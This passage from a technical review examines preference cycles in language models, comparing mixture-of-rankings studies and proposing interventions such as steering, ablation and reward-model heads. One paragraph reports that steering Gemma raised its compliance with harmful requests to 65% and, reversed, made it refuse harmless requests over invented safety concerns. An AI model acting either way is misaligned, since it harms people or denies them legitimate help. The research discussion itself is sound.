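The rate for coin tossing is higher in Buchanan and Foster's experiment because they counted only sets in which the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. A coin toss for the third answer then produces a cycle half the time. This rule excludes transitive sets in which B comes first or last, but it never excludes a cycle. One model that they trained cycled in five of the 120 sets that qualified, or 4.2%. If it faced the same 180 sets as the other models, it cycled in 2.8% of all sets.

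Options that are close in value produce more cycles, and the experiments differed in how close their options were. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, so three outcomes picked at random will often differ greatly in value. Xu and colleagues deliberately included models of similar quality, and Buchanan and Foster included portfolios designed to be equally attractive.

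Sampling also matters. Suppose a model has three equally spaced scores and independent noise, and an experimenter records one answer per pair:

| Better of two neighbouring options chosen | Best chosen over worst | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.02% |

The ranking is the same in every row. An experimenter who collected many answers and counted only majority choices would find no cycles in any row.

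### What rarer cycles could mean

More capable models give more decisive answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that average confidence rose with capability, and Wang and colleagues found that capability correlated with strength of preference at 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for work tasks. The fall in cycles could therefore come from firmer answers alone, with no change in how models combine their criteria. Researchers could test this by calculating how many cycles to expect from each model's fitted scores and noise, and comparing that with the number observed.

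Firm answers alone don't show that a model has a consistent ranking, however. A model that gave a fixed but arbitrary answer to each pair would be completely decisive and still cycle in a quarter of sets. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that greater confidence could reflect such arbitrary answers, so they also measured cycles. The largest models cycled in less than 1% of sets, which shows that their answers mostly fit a common ranking.

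These rates are also evidence against a majority vote among criteria that rank outcomes in unrelated ways, which would produce cycles in 5.6% to 8.8% of sets. A vote among criteria that mostly agree could still produce rates this low. Random sets of outcomes are a weak test for conflicting criteria, because the outcomes' advantages are seldom balanced like those of May's marriage partners.

The cycle rate can't show whether models use a single criterion or a weighted sum of several. Wang and colleagues' analysis of what makes a question attractive is more informative. They estimated the effect of each feature on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A question that allowed a very helpful answer gained 204 points, while one whose honest answer would be unwelcome lost 310. A question with both features would therefore score 106 points lower than one with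 neither, and models would choose it over the other about 35% of the time.

That looks like a weighted sum because the statistical model adds up the effects of features by design. A single standard, such as how well the user would receive the answer, could also depend on both features.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict each outcome's score from the model's internal activity for that outcome alone. The predictions were better for larger models and came close to the scores fitted to the models' choices. Larger models therefore seem to contain enough information to determine an option's total value before they compare it with another. This doesn't establish that the choice depends on that value, or how many considerations contribute to it.

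The few cycles that remain need not come from several criteria either. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios by a single score, the expected return minus a penalty for risk. The version with the smaller penalty never cycled, but the other cycled in five of 120 sets, even though its estimated penalty was within about 1% of the target. Buchanan and Foster had corrected for position and read the logits directly, so neither order nor sampling explains these cycles. They probably come from small departures from the intended score on individual pairs. A model trained to follow one score can therefore still cycle in 4% of sets, and finding out whether a model's remaining cycles reflect several rankings requires testing whether its choice rates fit a mixture of rankings.

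## Whether language models mix several consistent rankings

Two studies tested whether language models' choices come from several rankings, and their results appear to conflict. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, concluded that many models draw on more than one consistent ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that no mixture of rankings could reproduce most of the choices they recorded.

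### Testing for independent noise

Chawla and colleagues gave seven models with public weights four tasks of 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an experiment which put such dilemmas to the public. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and with the two items in both orders.

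The first question was whether one fixed score per item plus independent noise could explain the answers. If so, the choice rates should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For every triple, ordered by how often each item won overall, Chawla and colleagues calculated the shortfall

max(p(A,B), p(B,C)) − p(A,C)

and counted it as zero if it was negative. Sampling error alone produces some shortfalls. To estimate how large these would be, they fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning rises with its lead in overall win rate, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve.

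The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. Pooling different wordings and orders can't fully explain this excess, because it remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. The typical excess varied widely, from 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities.

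The test excludes a single ordering only when noise is independent and of the same kind for every item, so Chawla and colleagues' conclusion that no single ordering can explain these results is too strong. Some of their dilemmas include a crossing signal, so two items can describe the same sort of person crossing legally or illegally. These items share most of their features and so most of the model's errors, like a trip to Rome and the same trip with an extra dollar. Shared errors can produce a large shortfall even if the model has a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such correlated noise from several rankings.

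A shortfall doesn't necessarily mean there is a preference cycle either. Singh and Davidov note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) that a cycle occurs only if the cyclic part of the preferences outweighs the transitive part.

The random letters used to label the options may also have contributed to the shortfalls. In the published procedure, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and order. A model that favours some letters would be biased towards the same option whenever it saw that pair, and its biases on other pairs would be unrelated. This would produce shortfalls that the controls for wording and order would not remove, and Chawla and colleagues did not test for it.

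### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

They then fitted a model with up to five components, each of which has its own score for every item. One component, drawn at random, decides each choice:

p(x,y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))]

Here πₖ is the probability of drawing component k, and θₖ(x) is its score for item x. With probability αₖ the choice is a fair coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula. Chawla and colleagues added the coin toss because language models sometimes refuse to choose in hard dilemmas, or state that they are picking at random.

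They measured the number of components by exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which gives 2 for two equally common components and less if one is rarer. The answers that people had given to the moral dilemmas, for example, split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which makes an effective number of 2.57. The language models ranged from 1.00 to 4.89:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
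|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that had not converged properly, so those figures are less reliable.

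Some components are easy to interpret. The largest human component favors saving children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals, while the second favors saving doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single component resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but Gemma 3's components resemble neither.

The component counts are less reliable. Four of the seven models have more components on the moral dilemmas than the human data, which came from a crowd. It would be surprising if DeepSeek-R1 held more systems of value than a crowd of people, so some of its components probably reflect other irregularities. The human judgments were also spread less evenly across pairs.

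Large violations also do not go with many components. OLMo's answers about half-lives had one of the largest excess shortfalls, nearly 8 percentage points, but only one component. Across the 27 combinations for which Chawla and colleagues report both the excess shortfall and the number of components, the correlation between them is about 0.3 and not statistically significant. Something other than a mixture must explain at least some of the violations.

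To check the method, they simulated answers from known mixtures. They report that it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, mostly because it misjudged the rarer ones. It also failed when coin-tossing dominated, or when there were many components with similar scores. Figures near 5, the most the model allows, are therefore the least certain. All the simulated answers came from mixtures, so these checks don't show how many components the method would find in answers produced another way.

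The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, and these frequencies alone can't determine the number of rankings. The method gets a definite answer by assuming that each component follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The narrow intervals around the estimates, such as 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1, depend on that assumption.

### Predicting new pairs

A model with five sets of scores will fit past answers better than a model with one, even if the extra scores capture only chance variation. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden answers, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without coin-tossing.

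The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, where there is good evidence of structure that a single score misses. A bias towards particular letters can't explain the gains, because the letters for a hidden pair are unrelated to those for other pairs.

The gains were small or absent for cities and jokes. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the fits for these tasks having close to one component, but they estimated several components for four of the seven models on cities and five on jokes. These extra components may reflect little that carries over to new pairs.

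### Rankings of facts

If a model had learned from authors with different tastes and values, one would expect it to have several rankings of jokes or moral dilemmas. But cities and isotopes each have only one correct order, and Chawla and colleagues had even left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of each other.

Some of the disagreement concerns particular cities. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third, and the most common component ranks it 41st of the 50. Strong stochastic transitivity fails in 13.8% of the triples that include Denver, compared with 5.7% overall. Qwen 2.5 places Louisville just as inconsistently. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. They suggest that a model with partial knowledge of a hard subject develops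 several wrong rankings, whereas a model with no knowledge develops only one.

Confusion about individual items can produce cycles without several criteria. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a set of four dice known as Efron's dice:

| Die | Six faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
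| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two times in three. Suppose the numbers are a model's guesses at the populations of four cities, in hundreds of thousands, and the model makes a fresh guess for each city in every comparison. It always picks the city with the larger guess, so it has one criterion, but its majority choices form a cycle.

A mixture of rankings would fit these choices perfectly, because every set of guesses ranks the cities. Three of the cities have two possible guesses each, which makes eight combinations and eight different rankings. The number of rankings therefore grows with the number of cities that have more than one possible guess, and does not depend on how many standards the model applies.

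Models may also sometimes take a shortcut. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models to compare cities, rivers, mountains and other things by a numerical property such as size, and separately asked for the numbers. The models' own numbers would have given the right answer more often than their direct comparisons did. The comparisons favoured more famous items, items listed in a particular position, and items whose names are associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, these three cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did.

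A model that sometimes compares populations and sometimes compares fame alternates between two rankings, though neither is a value. But if the pair being compared determines which method the model uses, the model could give the same cycle every time, which no mixture of consistent rankings can do. Lehmann and colleagues found signs of such a rule in larger models, which relied more on their numerical estimates when those estimates were accurate. Reasoning before answering made all the models follow their estimates more closely, but it may not remove the problem, since DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS also do this and still had two or three components on cities.

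Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o made the same factual mistakes regardless of the question's phrasing or language, but often gave inconsistent answers when substantially different prompts called for the same information. This pattern fits persistent errors better than random noise. It also suggests that a model's ranking may depend on the kind of question rather than vary at random.

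### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. There were six sets of seven situations, from more to less severe, and each set gave 21 pairs. One set included a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife who holds a bake sale for her husband's rivals.

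The models answered with a single token and without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly. They kept the two presentation orders separate, which gave 60 sets of 21 probabilities, and applied three tests to each set:

| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits the more probable choice in every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| One ranking fits, with every choice at least 90% probable | 8 of 60 (13%) |
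| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 (22%) |

With seven options, the triangle inequality is necessary for a mixture but no longer sufficient, so the third test used a computer to search for suitable weights on all 5,040 possible rankings. GPT-5.2 did best on the first two tests, passing the first in ten of its 12 sets and the second in six. It tied with DeepSeek V3.2 on the third, which each passed in five sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 never passed the third test.

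These rates are low for a model that is supposed to weigh moral values consistently, but they are far above chance. If coin tosses decided all 21 pairs, the choices would form a ranking 0.24% of the time. Mixtures of rankings can produce about 5% of the possible combinations of choice rates for five options, and no larger a share for seven.

However, not every ranking reflects a moral judgement. Reversing the presentation order changed the ranking, or the triples that violated it, in 26 of 30 cases (87%). In the fifth set, Llama 4 first ranked the sanctity violation worst and the loyalty violation least bad. With the order reversed, it ranked loyalty worst and sanctity least bad, and 20 of its 21 choices changed. A model that always picked the first situation would change all 21. Llama 4's choices passed the test for a single ranking in both orders.

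### What averaging can create

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the tests for a single ranking and for a mixture of rankings. All four now ranked physical care first and loyalty last. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues report that this was also true of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave in both orders of the fourth set.

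They call this an aggregation artifact, and the mathematics supports that explanation. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can remove violations of the mixture model but cannot create them. Song and colleagues pooled both presentation orders in their earlier study of Llama models, which may be one reason they found so few violations.

With a single ranking, averaging can go either way, as this example from Wasson and colleagues shows:

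| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 60% | 90% | ranking ABC |
| Second set | 20% | 90% | 0% | ranking BCA |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | cycle |

Whether averaging misleads depends on what is averaged. Averaging over presentation orders can remove an artifact of how the options were presented, as it did for the imaginary model that added 3 to the score of whichever option came first. That model's choice rates in either order alone fit no mixture of consistent rankings, but the averaged rates fit both a mixture and the model's true ranking.

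Averaging over levels of severity is harder to defend because the situations differ. A model might reasonably rank running over a squirrel as worse than one sanctity violation but not as bad as another. People had also rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every set, so the models' agreement about which ranks first and which ranks last may reflect severity.

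### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ in several ways that affect how well a mixture does:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | seven with public weights, 7 to 35 billion parameters | five widely used models, not reasoning |
| Options | 50 in each task | seven in each set |
| Data | sampled answers, pooled over wordings and orders | exact probabilities for one wording and one order |
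| Meaning of "random utility" | fixed scores with independent, identical noise | any mixture of rankings |
| Question about mixtures | does one predict better than a single ranking? | does one fit exactly? |

Chawla and colleagues and Wasson and colleagues use "random utility model" differently, so they disagree less than they appear to. Chawla and colleagues' rejection of these models rules out a single noisy ranking but not a mixture of rankings. When Wasson and colleagues reject a random utility model for a set of choices, they rule out every mixture, including the mixture Bradley–Terry model with any number of components.

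A mixture can also predict choices better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Chawla and colleagues compared it only with single rankings, and did not check whether the observed choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality. Wasson and colleagues' test, by contrast, can reject a mixture over a tiny discrepancy, even when the choices are nearly consistent. If a model takes A over B and B over C 99.9% of the time and A over C 99% of the time, no mixture fits, because the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.008, and a mixture allows at most 2. Three of the sets that fitted one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair failed the mixture test, though the total for any triple in such a set can't exceed 2.1.

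Pooling the answers may account for much of the remaining difference. Chawla and colleagues checked the shortfalls separately for each wording and order, but fitted the mixture to all the answers together. A model that followed one ranking when told to act as a professional comedian and another without that instruction would appear to have two components, even though the prompt, rather than chance, determined which ranking it followed. Wasson and colleagues' results show that pooled answers can easily fit a mixture when the separate sets don't.

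### One component at a time

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament that makes decisions by something like voting. In their formula, however, the members alternate, with one chosen at random to make each decision alone.

Makhijani and Ugander give a formula for a noisy joint vote. If three criteria favour x over y with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the majority decides, then

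p(x,y) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

If three criteria rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, with neighbouring options 2 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A over B a probability of 0.88 under two of the criteria and 0.02 under the third. Alternation, which draws one criterion at random, gives A over B 59% of the time, while a majority vote of the three gives it 78% of the time. The rates are the same for B over C and C over A, so the three rates add up to 1.78 for alternation and 2.34 for the vote. With larger differences in score, the vote can make the cycle almost certain, but the total for alternation can never exceed 2.

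Accurate predictions don't show whether a vote or a mixture produced the choices. Makhijani and Ugander tested their voting model on many people's ratings of 100 jokes. The data came from a mixture of raters who had not voted jointly, yet the model's prediction error was 32% lower than that of the best other model they tried.

Language models might also use a skew-symmetric evaluator. Chawla and colleagues didn't compare their mixture with the general preference model of Zhang and colleagues. That model could reproduce the sets that failed Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, but so could a suitable joint vote or, in some cases, a single ranking with a bonus for position.

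## Interventions that could separate the explanations

Single evaluators, joint votes and mixtures of rankings can all fit the same record of choices, so more choices of the same kind may not show which one produced a cycle. An experimenter can learn more by weakening one suspected criterion and watching which choices change. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings they inferred need this sort of independent support, for example from the models' internal activity.

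### What removing a criterion should do

Take a chooser whose three criteria rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and who decides each pair by majority vote. If the experimenter removes one criterion, the votes change as follows:

| Criterion removed | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–1 | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| ABC | 1–1 | 1–1 | 2–0 |
| BCA | 2–0 | 1–1 | 1–1 |
| CAB | 1–1 | 2–0 | 1–1 |

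Removing one criterion makes the choice it had opposed unanimous and leaves the other two pairs tied. The experimenter can write down in advance which pair each removal should strengthen. If each removal strengthened a pair at random, all three would match the prediction only one time in 27.

Other processes respond differently. The next table shows how often the chooser makes each choice before and after the experimenter removes the criterion ABC, or the attribute that ranks the options in that order. The criteria are noisy, and each places neighbouring options 2 points apart. In the attribute rows, the options' scores on the three attributes are 3, 2 and 1 for A, 2, 1 and 3 for B, and 1, 3 and 2 for C.

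| Process | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint vote | 78% → 45% | 78% → 45% | 78% → 88% |
| Alternation | 59% → 45% | 59% → 45% | 59% → 88% |
| Sum of square-rooted attribute differences | 64% → 40% | 64% → 40% | 64% → 88% |
| Weighted sum of attributes | 50% → 27% | 50% → 27% | 50% → 88% |
| Single evaluator with the options on a circle | 70% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 70% → 50% |
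| Ranking ABC with unequal errors | 95%, no change | 95%, no change | 25%, no change |
| Fixed scores plus a bonus for the first option | 98%, no change | 98%, no change | 73%, no change |

The last two rows assume that the removed consideration never affected the scores. If it did, removing it would replace one ranking with another.

The circle evaluator scores a pair as x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Deleting the first number from every option makes both terms zero, so all three pairs become ties.

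A joint vote and alternation lead to the same final rates, because a vote between two criteria with a coin toss for disagreements gives the same results as picking one of them at random, so only the size of the change distinguishes them. With 100 answers per pair before and after the intervention, the 29-point rise under alternation would be about five standard errors, and the 10-point rise under a joint vote would be about two.

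The removal would also strengthen the preference in the predicted pair under a fixed weighted sum, but a fixed weighted sum never produces a cycle. The experimenter therefore needs both results, because the removal shows that several considerations affect the choice and the earlier cycle shows that a fixed weighted sum doesn't combine them. Even then, an evaluator that adds the square roots of differences behaves much like a vote, which is expected because the same formula can describe several attributes or several states of a bet.

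Counting cycles would be a poor way to score this experiment. With noiseless criteria, a person who alternates produces a cycle in a third of rounds before the removal and a quarter afterwards, so the count changes little even though the choices within individual pairs change a great deal.

Position bias can also hide the effect of removing a criterion. Suppose a language model votes by three criteria but picks the first option when they tie, and the experimenter always shows the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. After the experimenter removes the first criterion, the model still picks A over B and B over C because of their position, and C over A because both remaining criteria favor C, so the whole cycle survives. The experimenter therefore has to show every pair in both orders.

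### Equalising the options on one attribute

The simplest intervention changes the options. With May's marriage partners, the experimenter would make all three equally intelligent and leave their looks and wealth alone. C is better-looking and richer than A, so students who count attributes should now agree on C over A and split on the other two pairs. Equalising looks instead should strengthen the choice of A over B, and equalising wealth should strengthen the choice of B over C.

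The main weakness is that an attribute in the description may not match a criterion the chooser uses. If a student expects clever people to earn more, making the partners equally clever also changes what the student expects about their future wealth. The problem is worse with natural options such as questions or essays. When Wang and colleagues had 20 language models label questions on 15 features, agreement between the models averaged 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting a question to make its honest answer less unwelcome might therefore change a different feature for each model.

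Equalising the options on one criterion also brings them closer together in value. Xu and colleagues found more cycles among answers of similar quality, so the intervention could add cycles through error while removing that criterion's influence on the choice.

Tversky changed the spacing of his gambles, but he didn't make them equal on one attribute. Nobody appears to have run the full set of removals on a stable cycle, in people or in language models.

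### Telling a model to disregard something

With a language model, the experimenter can leave the options unchanged and add an instruction such as "ignore wealth". The prediction is the same as for removing the attribute, but the model still reads the information and may be unable to ignore it.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how much information about a person's race and gender changes a model's decisions about them. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to get 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each decision that left both out. The table gives the average distance between a model's answers with and without this information, in log-odds of "yes" against "no".

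| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from truly blind ones. Part of that movement was a general shift towards "yes", which would largely cancel when a model compares two options. Pairwise choices might therefore be less affected, but this needs checking.

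One check is to compare the instruction with actual deletion on options where deletion is possible. In a related method, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates the costs that a model's decisions imply before and after a prompt states an objective, then tests whether the estimate moves towards that objective, overshoots it or moves away from it.

An instruction can also create the criterion the experimenter is looking for. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to prompts, and the models' choices between tasks shifted accordingly. Telling a model to disregard honesty might bring honesty into a decision where it had played no part. A useful control would mention honesty without asking the model to disregard it. This design has also not been tested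 on preference cycles.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers, which successive layers update. Steering adds a fixed pattern, called a vector, to those numbers while the network runs. Ablation deletes a vector or sets some of the numbers to zero.

In an early case from 2023, researchers altered one drive in a maze-solving network and left another in place. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese where the paths divided. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to do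 so. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector produced both effects at once.

Those results come close to removing a single criterion, but two drives can't produce a cycle by majority vote. The experiment also revealed a problem for ablation. Editing the 11 channels that track the cheese redirected the network less effectively than moving the cheese itself, so the network must have tracked it in other ways too.

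Researchers have since steered language models' preferences much more strongly. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B choose between tasks, fitted one score per task, and found a vector in the model's activity that predicted those scores. They added the vector to the model's activity over the text of one task and subtracted it over the text of the other. Across 150 pairs, each shown in both orders, the model chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

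Deleting the vector, however, changed only 1–2% of choices, while deleting random vectors changed 4–25%. Steering shows that the vector can control the choice, but the model makes nearly the same choices without it, probably because the same information is available elsewhere in the network. An experimenter who ablated a real criterion and saw a cycle survive could easily conclude that the criterion was never there.

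The vector also represents how much the model favours a task overall, so it is unsuitable for separating criteria. Adding it to option A should make the model choose A over B more often and C over A less often, without changing how often it chooses B over C. That would break a cycle whatever its cause. Gilg and colleagues did not test cycles, and the scores they started from can't represent them.

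Steering also has side effects. At a strength where Gemma's text was still coherent, steering with the same vector raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering the other way made it refuse harmless requests, sometimes citing invented safety concerns. If an intervention changes this much, a change in the cycle is weak evidence about any particular criterion. The method also may not work in other models. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a vector predicted the scores even better, but steering moved the choice rate by only 6 percentage points in a ten-pair pilot, compared with 94 in Gemma.

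The removal test needs a separate vector for each criterion. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen2.5 7B: directions that each shift the model's priority between two particular values. When the experimenters steered one pair of values with a direction meant for another, the priority still moved by more than ten points in 86% of 90 comparisons. They conclude that the directions share a component. In a cycle, all three interventions could therefore strengthen the same pair, even if the model has three criteria.

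### Reward models with separate objectives

Reward models, which score responses during training, offer a cleaner case because the experimenter can choose the objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on examples of helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. They found the neurons most active for each objective and set the top 10% to zero. The harmlessness models' accuracy on harmlessness tests fell by 12 percentage points, and the helpfulness models' accuracy on helpfulness tests fell by 7 points. Accuracy on the opposing tests rose slightly.

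The rise looks like the effect of one criterion no longer overriding another, but damage that made the models more random would also explain it, by moving accuracy towards 50%. On helpfulness tests with two responses to choose from, almost every accuracy moved that way. The harmlessness models rose from 18% to 35% on one easy test, where they had been systematically wrong, and fell from 74% to 62% on an adversarial one, where they had been mostly right.

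The strengthened pair is the most informative part of the removal prediction, because noise pulls all three choice rates in a cycle towards one half, and only the loss of an opposing vote should raise one of them. The test works best when the criteria are somewhat noisy, because a choice the model already makes every time can't become more frequent.

Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the two objectives shared nearly half of their neurons. They copied the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both objectives, first from a helpfulness model and then from a harmlessness model, and the scores moved in opposite directions. Ablating such neurons to remove one criterion would damage the other as well.

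Some reward models keep the objectives apart by design. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares several designs, including one with separate outputs, or heads, for helpfulness and harmlessness and a final head that combines them into a weighted score. *ENCORE* (2025) combines several safety heads, each for one attribute or rule, using weights it calculates from the heads' scores. Switching off a head would remove exactly one criterion. But these models give each response a single score, so they can't cycle, even with heads removed. Replacing the final weighted score with a majority vote of three heads would give a model that cycles on suitable responses and lets the experimenter switch off one criterion at a time. Nobody seems to have built one for this purpose.

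### Temperature and reasoning

Changing a sampling setting, usually temperature, is easier than changing a network's internals. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains that temperatures below one shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and that at zero the model always picks the most likely one.

When a model answers with a single token, as in the experiments by Buchanan and Foster, temperature divides the log-odds between the two options, so it can't change which one is more likely. If the more likely options in each pair follow a ranking, cycles caused by sampling noise should disappear as the temperature approaches zero. If they form a cycle, that cycle should become certain. Varying the temperature can therefore separate sampling error from other causes of cycles, but it can't separate a joint vote, a single evaluator and a position bias in a fixed order, which could all produce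 the same result.

Testing one-token answers against mixtures of rankings has a weakness, because the result can depend on the sampling temperature, which changes nothing inside the model. Suppose a model makes each of the three choices in a cycle two thirds of the time. The rates add up to 2, the most a mixture allows. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 2:1 to 4:1, so each rate rises to 80%, the total becomes 2.4, and no mixture fits. Doubling the temperature instead lowers the total to 1.76. The model also takes no random step before a one-token answer, so it can't pick a criterion at random, and "alternation" here describes only the pattern of probabilities.

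When a model reasons before answering, sampling can affect which criterion it uses, because one chain of thought may focus on price and another on speed. If a model alternates in this way, the consideration that dominates each chain should predict the choice. At temperature zero, the model should produce the same chain each time it compares a given pair, which could turn an irregular cycle into a stable one.

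Researchers have tested the effect of reasoning on cycles, but not whether that effect depends on temperature. The judges in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), like Xu and colleagues' judge, produced more cycles when they reasoned before comparing two responses, even though reasoning made their judgements more accurate. These results count against the idea that cycles come only from hasty answers. They are consistent with a model raising different considerations for different pairs, but the experiments didn't check whether this happened in the reasoning. It is an open question whether reasoning would change the moral rankings that Wasson and colleagues collected without it.

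Temperature and reasoning effort settings do not always work as intended. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that 47 of the 105 models it accessed through a commercial service ignored a request for temperature zero. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 5 changed how often the model reasoned at all, but not how concentrated its choices were or how strongly they depended on position. Experiments that vary effort should therefore measure the length of the reasoning rather than rely on the setting.

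### Training models with known criteria

None of these tests has a known error rate, because nobody knows how many criteria an ordinary language model has. Researchers could measure the error rates on models they have trained to have a specific number of criteria.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did the first half of this. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as condos, and gave each character random weights for five attributes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. The weights implied by the models' later choices correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 and 0.87.

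Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on models whose internals they could examine. Midway through training, one model's choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports of its weights barely matched its choices (0.25). Asking a model which criteria it used therefore can't replace an intervention. They also removed the trained changes one layer after another. Late in training, the preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than before, so an ablation that works at one stage of training could miss its target at another.

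In both studies the characters choose by a weighted sum, so their preferences can't cycle. A test of the removal prediction would need characters who choose by majority vote, and others who alternate. The experimenter would have to build the rule in, for instance by training a separate head for each criterion and then counting the heads' votes, because training on the characters' choices isn't enough to install it. The evaluator that Zhang and colleagues proposed can learn any cyclic choices, and a network trained on a committee's choices might likewise learn to reproduce them without implementing the committee.

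That evaluator is also the natural control. Researchers train language models with it, as in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and the experimenter could fit it to the same cyclic choices. Testers would then apply the removal test to both kinds of model without knowing which was which. If the test works, it should find three criteria in the committees and none in the controls.

Zhang and colleagues' evaluator might fail as a control. It adds up scores from several blocks, each holding two numbers per response. With three options and three blocks, each block could learn to reproduce one criterion's votes, and the sum would be the majority's margin. Removing a block would then strengthen the preference in exactly the predicted pair. For predicting its behavior, such an evaluator would have three criteria, even though nobody designed it to have them.

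Success on trained models would not guarantee success on ordinary ones, whose criteria may overlap as much as the objectives in Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models did. But trained models would allow a test that choices alone can't provide. An experimenter could train a model with five criteria, Condorcet's three plus ABC and its opposite, CBA. The last two cancel on every pair, so the model would make the same choices as one with only Condorcet's three. If the experimenter then switched off CBA, the votes for A over B and for B over C would go from 3–2 to 3–1, and C over A would become a tie.
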